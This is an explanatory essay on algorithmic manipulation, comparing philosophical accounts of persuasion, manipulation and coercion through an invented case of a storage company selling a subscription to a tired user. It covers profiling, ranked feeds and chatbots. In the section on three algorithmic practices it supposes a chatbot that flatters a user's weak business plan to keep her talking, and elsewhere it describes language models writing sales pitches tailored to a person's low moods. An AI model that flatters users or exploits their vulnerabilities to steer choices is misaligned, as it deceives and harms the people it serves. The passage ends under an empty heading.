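# Algorithmic manipulation: where persuasion ends and coercion begins

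## What do persuasion, manipulation and coercion mean, and which AI systems are at issue?

Algorithmic manipulation is the use of software to steer what people believe or choose by exploiting the way they decide. The software usually collects data about individuals, infers things they never disclosed, and uses those inferences to tailor what each person sees. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, trace the public worry to 2016 and the years after, when the data analytics firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of profiling voters in several countries and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". Since then the worry has spread from political advertising to social media feeds, shopping sites and chatbots. The philosophers, psychologists and lawyers who write about algorithmic manipulation do not always define its main terms the same way.

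### One subscription, sold three ways

In an invented case, Ines stores her photographs and papers on the free plan of an online storage service. It is late on a Sunday, she is tired, and the company wants her to buy a subscription.

The staff could try to persuade Ines by writing to tell her that she has used 14 of her 15 free gigabytes, what the paid plan costs and what it adds, and by including a "no thanks" button that works. Persuasion is influence that openly offers reasons a person can weigh and reject. Ines may be too tired to weigh them well, but she can see that the company is trying to sell her the plan, and the offer does not depend on her being tired.

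They could also use something she never told them. The company's software has inferred from the hours she keeps and the way she types that her mood sinks on Sunday nights. The staff wait until then to make the offer, and add a line about how good it would feel to have one thing in life under control. This is manipulation under a working definition of the term as influence that works by impairing or exploiting how a person decides, without removing the person's options. Ines can still decline. Her low mood is a vulnerability, meaning a trait, state or situation that makes a person easier to influence against her own judgement.

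Or they could threaten her. She subscribes by midnight or they delete her files. This is coercion: influence that works by force or threat, or by leaving a person no acceptable alternative. Formally Ines has a choice here too, but if the only copies of ten years of photographs sit on that server, it is not much of one. (Whether a company that stops giving away free storage is threatening anybody, or only changing its offer, is a question on which theories of coercion differ.)

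These definitions stay fairly close to those of Susser and colleagues, who describe persuasion as offering reasons that a person can evaluate, and coercion as narrowing someone's options until only one rational course remains. They point out that both are done openly. Ines knows when someone is arguing with her or threatening her. People who have been manipulated tend to find out afterwards, if at all, and then feel "played". Susser and colleagues therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In their view, it damages autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and aims and to act on them for reasons of her own. This is so even when the outcome is good for her, as it might be if Ines really needs the storage.

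Without the added line, the Sunday-night message could match the reasoned offer word for word. Only the timing and the inference behind it would differ, and Ines can see neither. Anyone who checked only the text would approve it. Susser and colleagues give a similar example of a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of depression during the hours when they are thought to feel worst. They do not object to a health website showing a doctor's contact details to visitors who came looking for a doctor.

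Manipulation has the least settled definition of the three terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into those that stress bypassing reason, those that stress trickery and those that stress pressure, and adds that some philosophers doubt a definition is possible. It opens with a list of everyday tactics that includes charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the adviser's. Most people would call at least some of these manipulative, but people notice when they are being nagged. This is a reason to treat hiddenness as a common feature of manipulation and to leave it out of the working definition. It is also an open question whether everything between rational persuasion and coercion counts as manipulation, or whether some of it is harmless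 influence of another sort.

Usage of "persuasion" also varies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to produce, reserves "rational persuasion" for honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. It uses "persuasive" much more widely, for almost any AI output that changes beliefs or behaviour, including phishing emails. Many experiments on AI follow the wider usage, so a finding that a chatbot is "persuasive" does not show whether it rationally persuaded people or manipulated them.

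### Profiling, recommending and conversing

To time a message to Ines's mood, a company has to estimate it. It can do this through profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, states or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes how profiling works in *What is ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making. An organisation gathers data such as searches, purchases and the movements of a phone. Its software looks for correlations between behaviour and characteristics across many people and sorts them into groups. It then applies a group's profile to an individual to predict what that person is like or will do. This often creates new personal information that the person never supplied. In one of the ICO's examples, an insurer analyses the words and tone of drivers'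 social media posts, classes the drivers as "safe" or "unsafe", and sets their premiums accordingly.

Such an inference can be wrong, since what holds for a group need not hold for each member. The people concerned may have no chance to correct it because, as the ICO remarks, profiling is "often invisible to people". Inferring a mood is a realistic example. Susser and colleagues recount that in 2017 an Australian newspaper published details of internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when young users felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook said that it had never used such information to target advertisements at teenagers, but did not deny that it could.

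A recommender system selects and ranks what each user sees, usually by predicting the user's response. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, in a release that the trade publication PPC Land dates to 20 January 2026. The software collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. Advertisements are also among the candidates. A model built on Grok, xAI's language model, estimates the probability that the user will respond to each post in various ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and ranks the posts by their totals.

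The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photograph, with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An argumentative post, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 and ranks first. If the operator lowers the weight of a reply to 1, the photograph ranks first by 0.11 to 0.09, even though the user and the posts are the same.

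Engagement is the measured use of a service, including likes, replies, clicks and time spent. Operators often train systems to increase engagement because they can count it directly, unlike whether users are later glad they spent time on the service.

Conversational AI is generative AI that talks with a person and adapts its replies to what they say. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Unlike a recommender, which selects existing content, a chatbot writes new text. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model produces each reply from the conversation so far and from the operator's instructions, which the user normally does not see. If Ines objects that the subscription is too expensive, or mentions that she has had an awful week, the next reply can address that. People tell a chatbot much that a profiling system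 would have to infer.

Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats or put AI sales agents on their websites. OpenAI announced that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks.

The three kinds of system work well together, and in Ines's case the combination might run like this:

1. The storage company logs when she opens the app, what she searches for and which notices she dismisses.
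2. Profiling software infers that she is low on Sunday nights and that reassurance works on her better than discounts do.
3. A recommender picks one of several stock offers for her, or a language model writes a new one.
4. The software records whether she ignores the offer, asks a question or pays.
5. The result adjusts the predictions for next time, both for Ines and for users who behave like her.

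No step in this loop is inherently manipulative. The same five steps could be used to learn that Ines responds best to a plain table of prices, and to send her one. Different companies can run different parts of the loop, though some companies could run all of it. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal AI agent that Facebook's parent company Meta launched in August 2026. Meta therefore runs both feeds and a conversational system, but this does not show that either uses the other's data.

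A company can also steer people without knowing anything about them. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, obstructs or misleads users into choices they would not otherwise make. A common example is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the user remembers to cancel. The storage company might also put the cancellation page five menus deep. *DSA Recital 67*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's Digital Services Act, describes dark patterns as practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". It also says they can "persuade" people into unwanted behaviour, again using the word in its wide sense. Susser and colleagues do not consider every dark pattern manipulative, since some hide nothing and are merely a nuisance. A fixed design treats all users alike, but a company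 with profiles could show the obstructive version only to users who are likely to give up.

### How this differs from older advertising

Complaints about manipulative advertising are much older than the internet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who in 1958 compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. But the philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and in 1997 Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. This history is a reason for some caution about newer claims about algorithmic manipulation. The influence now operates differently, but experiments are needed to establish how strong it is.

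A billboard shows the same picture to everyone who drives past, while profiling allows a message to be tailored to one person, down to the hour she receives it. The message can arrive as a phone notification or in the middle of a chat with friends, when her attention is elsewhere, and it can change in response to what she does. Software may be no better than a good door-to-door salesman at reading a customer's reactions and adjusting the pitch, but the salesman had one customer at a time, knew little about her before she opened the door, and was visible to her.

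The number of people within reach is much larger. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue that quarter. The user figure somewhat overstates the audience for ranked feeds because it includes people who only send messages. For conversational AI, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products.

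The cost of persuasion has also fallen, though not evenly. Writing a separate pitch for each of a million people used to require many copywriters, and a language model can now do it for very little. Bengio and colleagues caution that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which limits what an outsider with a chatbot and no audience can do. This limit matters less to a company that already owns the feed or the chat window. The storage company, for example, does not have to buy Ines's attention because she opens the app herself.

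Ines's case contains two boundaries. The boundary between persuasion and manipulation depends on how the influence affects her decision-making, and it lies somewhere between the reasoned offer and the message timed to her low mood. The boundary between pressure and coercion depends on what alternatives she has left. Suppose the company reminded her every day, raised the price for people who hesitate, or slowed down free accounts instead of threatening to delete her files. Each of these would make refusing harder or more expensive, and somewhere between them and the midnight deadline she would no longer have an acceptable way to say no. An influence can cross either boundary without crossing the other. For example, the deletion threat is coercive even though it hides nothing from her, and the Sunday-night message manipulates her while leaving all her options in place.

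## What makes an influence manipulative rather than persuasive?

Someone at Ines's storage company who wanted to make the Sunday-night message persuasive rather than manipulative would have to know what makes it manipulative. It may be that Ines cannot tell why the offer arrived when it did, that the message works on her mood, that it leads her to decide badly, or that nobody at the company cared whether she had a good reason to buy. Philosophers have built definitions of manipulation around each of these features. The definitions are usually tested against guilt trips and nagging, which almost everyone calls manipulative, and against frightening photographs on cigarette packets, which few people object to. A definition is too narrow if it leaves out the guilt trips and nagging, and too broad if it includes the photographs.

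### Bypassing reason

Most manipulation engages a person's reasoning, so bypassing reasoning can't be what separates it from persuasion. Ines reads the offer, thinks about it and pays. People who give in to flattery or a guilt trip also deliberate, if not very well. The clearest case of influence that bypasses reasoning would be a subliminal advertisement, in which the words "Drink Coke" flash up too briefly for anyone to notice and viewers buy the drink without having considered whether to. Such an advertisement would plainly be manipulative if it worked that way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of these techniques.

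A looser version treats any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. This version has difficulty with the warning photographs on cigarette packets. A smoker who already knows that smoking causes lung cancer learns nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung, so the photograph must affect her in some other way, yet few people would say that it manipulates her. People also rarely object when an applicant dresses up for a job interview, although the suit is poor evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary day.

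One reply is that the photograph is a rational influence, because fear is a fitting response to a deadly disease. A smoker who can recite the statistics and feels nothing may be the one who is reasoning badly. This seems right about the warnings, but the definition is still inadequate, because applying it now requires deciding which appeals to emotion are fitting. That is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

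A manipulator can also use good reasoning as a tool. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, retell an example by the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them sound arguments for protecting it and wins the election, but cares nothing about the environment herself. The voters reasoned as they should. This is less clearly manipulation than a subliminal advertisement is, since the voters got good arguments and may get the policies too. But anyone who does call it manipulation must accept that manipulation doesn't always bypass reason.

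### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) avoid the dispute about what is rational by making awareness the test. *Online Manipulation* defends their definition with two stories about someone who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In one, her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her and she gives in. In the other, different friends know that she worries about her weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends with the articles manipulated her, even though the martinis led to the worse decision. She could weigh the open temptation against other things and try to resist it, but she could not do this with a plot she knew nothing about.

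Graphic health warnings on cigarette packets are not manipulative by this standard. Anyone who sees one can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking and are using fear to do it, and people do not need to know the psychology in more detail than that. Susser and colleagues add that the case would be different if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials in the hope that smokers would take up drinking. The packets would look the same, but the public would be relying on a false assumption about the purpose of the warnings.

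Guilt trips are harder to classify because they can be done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels terribly guilty and cancels. Mike hides nothing from her. Nagging is even more open, since a teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the method nor the aim.

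Susser and colleagues reply that these are not cases of manipulation. They say that Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist the guilt, and that if she could, she acted on bad reasons and the decision was still her own. Neither description fits very well. By their own account, coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives, and Janice still has one, which is to go to New York. Bad reasons don't explain why a parent buys the phone on the thirtieth day, having heard no reason that the teenager did not give on the first. This could be called persuasion, but only if the word includes wearing someone down.

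Other philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This account fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as a friend while planning Othello's ruin, but it does not cover the teenager, whose intention is obvious to everyone in the house.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride manipulates him only if the buyer doesn't see through it. Whether the salesman manipulates people then depends on how alert they are, but Klenk thinks it should depend on what the salesman does. This objection does not rely on intuitions about guilt. Klenk also worries that governments would conclude from this view that they should teach the public to be more watchful, when they ought to restrain the companies.

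Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that it occurs only if the attempt works. Deceiving someone, for example, requires that she end up with a false belief, while lying to her does not. They therefore criticize manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could condemn such a practice without first finding a customer who was manipulated.

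### Trickery, interference and mistakes

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) recounts a story that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle asks what this has in common with lying, tempting someone or playing on her emotions. He answers that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation similarly but adds that the shortfall is typically not in the person's interest.

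This account best fits the case of Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and disproportionate jealousy. It also explains why a cigarette packet may acceptably evoke fear of lung cancer, since that fear suits the situation. A guilt trip counts as trickery if the guilt is excessive.

Whether Mike is a manipulator then depends on whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard, just as a liar is someone who says what he believes to be false. In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty, so on this version he is not manipulating her. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which Mike does manipulate Janice if her guilt is excessive. But this standard also seems to make a manipulator of someone who passes on a false belief in good faith.

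Nagging a parent does not seem to involve trickery by either standard, because the parent ends up believing nothing false. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds the case of a politician who makes sexist remarks because he expects the opposition's anger to rally his own supporters. He manipulates his opponents even though their anger is justified and they do not fall short of any ideal.

Gorin and Massimo Renzo look at how the person being influenced responds to reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Renzo (2025) defines it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. In his view, a manipulator needs the target to reason and uses that reasoning for his own ends, rather than bypassing it.

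The second half of Renzo's definition covers manipulation that turns out well. If Ines needs the storage but subscribes for the feeling of control, the company has still interfered with how she came to buy it.

It is hard to say which reasons count. Suppose a gambler believes a worthless racing tip, and a friend keeps steering the conversation away from it. The friend interferes with the gambler's response to the reasons he thinks he has, but helps him act on the reasons he actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other kinds of reasons, including moral and prudential ones, and observes that the approach is hard to evaluate until its defenders choose among them.

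Noggle has since widened his account. In a 2025 book, and again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), he argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, as in his earlier theory, or akrasia (weakness of will), in which people act against their own better judgement. The account now covers nagging, because a parent who buys the phone despite thinking it a bad idea has acted from weakness of will. Philosophers who count non-coercive pressure as manipulation in its own right can reach the same verdict without appealing to akrasia. They can also call it manipulation when the parent reasonably decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, since the teenager has applied the same pressure even though the parent has made no obvious mistake.

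### Carelessness, and doing without a definition

According to Klenk, manipulators want a person to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing so. They need not want anyone to go wrong. A persuader would drop a method that did not reveal reasons, while a manipulator would keep it as long as it worked. The teenager and the sexist politician both meet this description, and so does Gorin's environmentalist, who would have talked about something else if it had won more votes. Because the definition depends on what the influencer fails to care about, it also allows that people can manipulate without intending to.

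The photograph on a cigarette packet is not manipulative if officials chose it because it makes smokers grasp a danger they knew about only in the abstract, but it is if they would have used any image that cut sales.

The definition is broad. Parents who coax a toddler into a coat are often manipulating her, and lovers sometimes manipulate each other. Klenk accepts this because, on his view, calling an influence manipulative doesn't imply that it is right or wrong. A harder case is the plain table of prices that the storage company might send Ines because its software has found that she responds to it. The table is accurate and tells her what she needs to know. But under the definition, sending it was manipulative if the company would have sent a picture of a kitten instead had that sold more subscriptions. Some people will think this describes companies exactly, while others will think a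 customer who has received clear and relevant information has no grounds for complaint, whatever the sender's motives.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) concludes from the long run of counterexamples that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, he argues that non-argumentative influence and rational persuasion are often two aspects of the same thing. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which cases count as manipulation because they resemble clear examples of operating a person as if she were a machine. The features that contribute to this resemblance include intending to influence her in this way, getting into her head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, causing effects she does not want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. No one feature is required, and many come in degrees.

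Cohen's view explains why every other account fits some cases so well. It also means that two people can agree on all the facts about a message, still disagree about whether it is manipulative, and have nothing further to settle the disagreement. Jongepier and Klenk do not think vague boundaries are a fatal problem. They borrow a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists study mountains even though nobody has necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain. But they point out that if manipulative acts share no common element, no single moral reason can count against all of them.

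### Nudges, and the claim that some framing is unavoidable

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term. For example, a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level because people tend to take what is nearest. A surgeon who favours an operation might also tell the patient that 90 per cent survive it and not mention that 10 per cent die, knowing that patients agree more often when they hear the survival rate.

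Defenders of nudges point out that something has to be at eye level. The surgeon must give one figure or the other, and even if she gives both, one must come first. Since patients cannot escape framing, they argue, choosing the frame deliberately cannot be manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview, on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He notices a rival for the same job standing near the door and deliberately bumps him off the train just as the door closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones for choosing to bump his rival off the train.

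The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it does not show that every deliberate frame resembles the shove. The surgeon still has to describe the risk somehow. She could give both figures and check that the patient understands they describe the same risk. That is also a deliberate frame, and it leaves the patient better able to decide.

Every feed has to put some post first, and even a list with the newest posts on top favours people who post often. But this does not entitle a platform to put first whichever post a user will find hardest to leave alone.

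Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, largely because they define manipulation differently. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. By that definition, nutrition labels are not manipulative, and neither are most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota, which told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes in order to get the rest to pay. The figure was true, but its purpose may have been hidden. Klenk considers a cafeteria manager who arranges food to encourage healthy choices manipulative, even though he means well. Most ordinary nudges are the same for everyone. Susser and colleagues worry more about what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudges, which software tailors to one person's weaknesses.

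### Three algorithmic practices

The definitions give different results when applied to software, as three hypothetical cases show. In the first, a chatbot calls a user's weak business plan brilliant. Its maker discloses that it is an AI and that it has a warm, encouraging manner. In the second, an advertisement for storage looks like an ordinary post from a friend of a friend, and it reaches Ines on a Sunday night because software has inferred that she is feeling low. In the third, a feed ranks posts by predicted response, and its operator openly explains this. The table applies each definition to the three cases.

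| Account | Disclosed but flattering chatbot | Unlabelled advert timed to a mood | Openly ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not if the user still deliberates; yes if any non-rational influence counts | Same as for the chatbot | Same as for the chatbot |
| Hidden influence | No, if the user understands the disclosure | Yes | No, for users who know how it ranks |
| Trickery | Yes, if the maker knows the praise is inflated | Yes, since it passes for an ordinary post | Only if the operator means to distort attention |
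| Interference with reasons | Yes, if the maker wants users to overlook flaws | Yes, if the timing is meant to cloud her judgement | Only if the operator wants users to choose badly |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if the user overrates the plan | Yes, if she buys on a false belief or against her judgement | Yes, for users who scroll on against their judgement |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if praise is there only to keep users talking | Yes, if only sales matter | Yes, if only engagement matters |
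| Cluster concept | Partly | Close to a clear case | Partly |

The advert is manipulative on almost every account, so a regulator could act against it without choosing between them. Susser and colleagues say the practice described in the leaked Facebook documents would be "manipulative beyond any doubt", though the company denies having engaged in it. If the advert were labelled "sponsored", it would no longer pass as an ordinary post, but Ines still wouldn't know why she was seeing it on a Sunday.

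In the chatbot case, much depends on what disclosure achieves. People generally assume that praise is related to merit. Users who are told about the chatbot's encouraging manner learn that its praise may be unrelated to merit, but not how much to discount it. Jongepier and Klenk suggest distinguishing what a person knows in a detached way from what she keeps in mind while absorbed in using a service. She can know that the service is trying to influence her but lose sight of this while using it. If that is common, a notice at the start of a conversation does less than the hidden-influence account implies.

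Opinions differ most about social media feeds. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir people up. She knows the more radical accounts she follows are trying to provoke her, yet using Twitter still leaves her more resentful of the media and the Left. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated, although the hidden-influence account implies otherwise. His example concerns the people who write the posts, so it leaves open whether software with no intentions of its own can manipulate anyone.

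Some of a company's practices can also be more clearly manipulative than others. Susser and colleagues consider it clearly manipulative that Uber showed drivers maps of high demand that mixed current demand with predictions. They are less certain about Uber lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which the driver can see happening.

### Sunstein's approximate definition

Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) opens with test cases that include an engagement-driven feed, a father who guilt-trips his adult child into visiting, and the graphic warnings. He doubts that any single definition can cover all manipulation, and he offers two. The summary of his first chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

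Sunstein earlier defined manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues objected that deciding what counts as "sufficiently" is a value judgement. They used Sunstein's example of tricking a kidnapper to save the victim. If the trick is justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so under that definition it was not manipulation.

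Sunstein can accept such problems because he wants the definition for a limited purpose. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that it is time to recognise a moral right against manipulation. He is more hesitant about a legal right, because a general ban might be too vague for people to know what it forbids, or so broad that it covers ordinary conduct. He proposes to begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices, which he compares to theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. A legislature that bans hidden fees has to define them accurately, but it does not have to decide about Janice's father, since nobody proposes to prosecute him. The approximate definition helps to identify which practices to ban, and the courts then apply those specific bans.

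A list covers only the practices that legislators have already noticed, while software that tests thousands of variations can produce new ones, and an approximate definition offers little help with unfamiliar cases. Thinking of manipulation as theft also suits subscriptions better than politics. A voter whom a campaign frightens into staying home loses something, but not money. If the law forbids hidden fees because they take people's money, it is not obvious what the idea of manipulation adds. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and a short list of thefts would fit her view.

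A review in the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper, calls Sunstein's approach "extremely limited", given how much manipulation there is in advertising, lobbying and propaganda. That may be fair, but a law covering all of it would risk the vagueness and overbreadth that made Sunstein cautious. It would also give officials a good deal of power. Sarah Skwire, writing about a book on manipulative marketing, suspects that it calls a practice manipulative because consumers then make choices its authors consider irrational.

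Anne Barnhill thinks the argument over definitions may matter less in practice than it seems. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise her advice as finding out what concerns people when they call an online influence manipulative, then asking whether that form of influence is a problem, and why. For the Sunday-night message, this would mean asking separately about the secret inference, the timing and the line about control.

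### Is manipulation always wrong?

Most philosophers prefer to define manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. Allen Wood's reason is that if "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, as "murder" means wrongful killing, calling a company's message manipulative would condemn it without saying what was wrong with it.

Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few people would blame him, but philosophers disagree about whether anything counts against what he did. On one view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. The interrogator should therefore have used an honest method if he had one. On another view, manipulation is only *prima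 facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but in some situations the presumption disappears completely. If it disappears in this case, he had no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

Marcia Baron combines two views: that manipulation is presumed to be wrong, and that its wrongness may be outweighed by other considerations. The presumption lapses in a game, so a feint in football is not wrong at all. Elsewhere, manipulation is always wrong to some extent, even when it is justified overall. This seems to fit the case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend is probably right to do it, though it would be better to find a way that did not involve manipulating her.

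*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), which summarises another chapter of Sunstein's book, gives a Kantian and a welfarist explanation for the presumption. Kantians object that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Welfarists object that it replaces the choice of the person who has to live with the result with the choice of an outsider, who probably knows less about her life. The welfarist argument depends on the outsider knowing less, so it may weaken as profiling improves. If a company could predict better than Ines which plan would suit her, it could answer the welfarist objection but not the Kantian one.

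In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation altogether. He argues that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that manipulation is not inherently bad, describing it as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past psychological barriers when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, someone might use a non-rational influence to calm a nervous person's insecurities so that she can enjoy the company.

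How much this shows depends on what Cohen counts as manipulation. Many people would not say that putting a nervous guest at ease manipulates her, and a definition broad enough to include it will make manipulation look more benign. If manipulation has to impair or exploit the way someone decides, then a host who calms a guest has usually not manipulated her, since she can now think more clearly. The storage company did the reverse when it waited for Ines's mood to sink, and Cohen's defence of social tact does not excuse it.

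## When does pressure on a choice become coercion?

The storage company could leave Ines's moods alone and make it harder for her to refuse. Deciding which ways of doing this are coercive requires a theory of coercion.

### Nozick's conditions

Most current theories start from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who looked for conditions that are each necessary for coercion and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified list of six. If the company wants to stop Ines from staying on the free plan, it coerces her when all of these hold:

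1. The company aims to keep her from staying on the free plan.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. According to the claim, if she stays, the company will do something that makes staying less desirable to her than not staying.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not stay.
6. Part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The fourth condition requires only that Ines believe the threat, so a company that would never delete anything can still coerce her with a bluff. The fifth requires the threat to succeed. If Ines lets her photographs go, the company has only attempted to coerce her. Most philosophers accept this, but some, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that a person can use without success. The sixth excludes cases where the person complies for a reason other than the threat. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of a robbery victim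 who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

A threat also differs from a warning, even when the wording is identical. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick, discusses an employer that announces the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if it has decided to close in order to make a union vote less attractive to the workers. It is giving a warning if it would rather close than run a unionised factory and says so only to inform people. The case is disputed when the employer would close anyway but announces this to sway the vote. A storage company that can no longer afford free accounts is in much the same position when it tells Ines they are ending and hopes that she will pay.

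### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers can take the same form. A robber might say "Your money or your life", but so could a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would have stood without the proposal. A robber's victim will be hurt if she keeps her purse, which would not normally happen, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer gets no holiday if he doesn't pay, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

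Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and his best-known example shows the difference. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is surely the right answer. When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter in those cases, they should matter in every case. But most customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a supplier that cuts off people who don't pay their bills seems to be coercing them.

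Expectations can also mislead. A second handout titled *Coercion* (2026), on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, discusses his example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, sets two tests. Under the first, which uses a moral baseline, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the other party would violate her rights. Under the second, a threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice except to give in. What is reasonable depends partly on what is demanded. In Kiener's example, someone whose flowers will otherwise be trampled is not entitled to kill a person, but someone whose arm will otherwise be cut off may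 be entitled to damage a car.

Wertheimer's tests help decide whether a company that stops giving away storage is threatening anyone. Ines probably has no right to free storage for life, so if the company ends it and gives her time to download everything, it has made her a worse offer. She has a much stronger claim to her own photographs, so destroying the only copies would leave her worse off than she ought to be, whatever the terms of service say.

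Under this approach, nobody can identify coercion without first making a moral judgement. Critics object that a police officer's threat to shoot someone who won't drop a gun seems coercive even when it is entirely legitimate. The approach is also difficult to apply in practice because people disagree about what a platform owes its users, so disputes over whether it coerces them will often be about what it owes them.

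### One scale or two dimensions

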